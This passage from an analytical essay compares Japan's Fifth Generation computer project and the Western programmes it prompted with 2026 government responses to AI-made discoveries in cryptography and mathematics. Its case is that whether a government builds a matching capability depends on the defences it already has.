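Rivals saw a threat in Japan's Fifth Generation project, but almost no skill. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented the plan at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981 and opened a research institute for it the following April. The ministry wanted computers that could reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. They were to perform up to a billion logical inferences a second, compared with tens of thousands for machines of the time.

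The table sets its budget beside those of the Western programmes that followed.

| Programme | Dates | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | More than 50 billion yen, or about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates |
| Alvey (Britain) | Five years from 1983 | £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion |
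| Esprit, first phase (European Community) | 1984–1988 | 1.5 billion ECU, half of it from industry (the ECU was the forerunner of the euro) |

The three Western programmes each had a larger budget than the project that had alarmed their sponsors. American computer and chip companies also pooled some of their research in a consortium, MCC, and hired Bobby Ray Inman, a former NSA director, to run it. In 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law for such joint research.

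Japan's plan was persuasive because Japanese companies had already taken large shares of the world markets for cars, televisions and memory chips. A Western minister could therefore worry about computers without believing in logic programming. In the rule's terms, V was so large that a modest q was enough. An identical plan from a country with no electronics industry would probably have attracted little interest beyond a few academic visitors.

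The programmes were only partly responses to Japan. European officials had been courting the big electronics firms before the Tokyo conference, partly out of concern about American competition, and researchers in every country had projects they wanted funded. Like Sputnik, the Japanese plan helped existing proposals win support. But the size and timing of Alvey are hard to explain without the Japanese plan.

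Unlike the cryptography agencies, these governments tried to match what they feared, probably because the threat was of a different kind. A country can protect itself from a codebreaker by changing its codes, but if a rival makes better computers, it must either close its market or make good computers itself. The stakes view is therefore incomplete. A threat makes a government act, but whether it tries to build the capability depends on what other defences it has.

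### Agencies that always respond

A sceptic could say that the contrast between mathematics and cryptography reflects only which subjects have a government agency assigned to them, and has little to do with stakes. NIST, the NSA and the NCSC exist to assess weaknesses in encryption, and they would comment on any prominent attack. No agency has the job of responding to theorems.

The record partly supports the sceptic. President Trump signed an order to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography in June 2026, months before the discoveries became public. According to Matishak and Martin, the order gave agencies until 2035 to finish and set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Britain's own timetable begins with the highest-priority systems, which are due by the end of 2030. Whitehouse did not change it, but said the discovery should end any idea that the dates were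 optional. *Cryptographic agility* (2026), an NCSC blog post from the same week, also advises organisations to keep their plans up to date with cryptography's unusually fast development.

NIST's reassurance is therefore routine work, but the NSA asked for immediate acceleration, and Soghoian reports that NIST will soon publish a more aggressive schedule for retiring older encryption. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that a warning like the NSA's was "quite rare". The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the British prime minister's office said it agreed with the American assessment.

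The objection also does not explain why these agencies exist. States set up codebreaking and code-protecting offices because they had learned, often in wartime, how much harm a broken code can do. In this sense, the agencies' standing duty is itself an earlier response to the same danger. Alvey and Esprit are clearer cases because no existing office was responsible for answering a Japanese computer project, so governments created new organisations to do it.

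### How much a few weeks can show

The short time elapsed is a more serious problem for the comparison. On 5 December the Riemann proof was fifteen days old and OpenAI's manuscripts were about two months old. South Korea responded to AlphaGo in two days, but most government responses to earlier milestones took months or years.

The formula used earlier for secrecy, (1 − d) / (2 − d), also works for delay if d is the share of eventual responses that would have appeared by now. Suppose a government has a 50% chance of responding to the Riemann proof, and 10% of responses would appear within fifteen days. Fifteen days of silence then lowers the probability of a response only from 50% to about 47%, so a reader who thought a Chinese programme likely on 20 November should still think so.

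The cryptography agencies did not really act within days, either. Anthropic had given the American government its lattice results before publishing them, and officials must have known about the undisclosed discoveries for some time before they coordinated a warning with eight companies. Mathematicians and science ministries had no advance notice of the Riemann proof. A fairer comparison would wait until China's science ministry sets its next research budget, which could include the computing access that Yau asked for.
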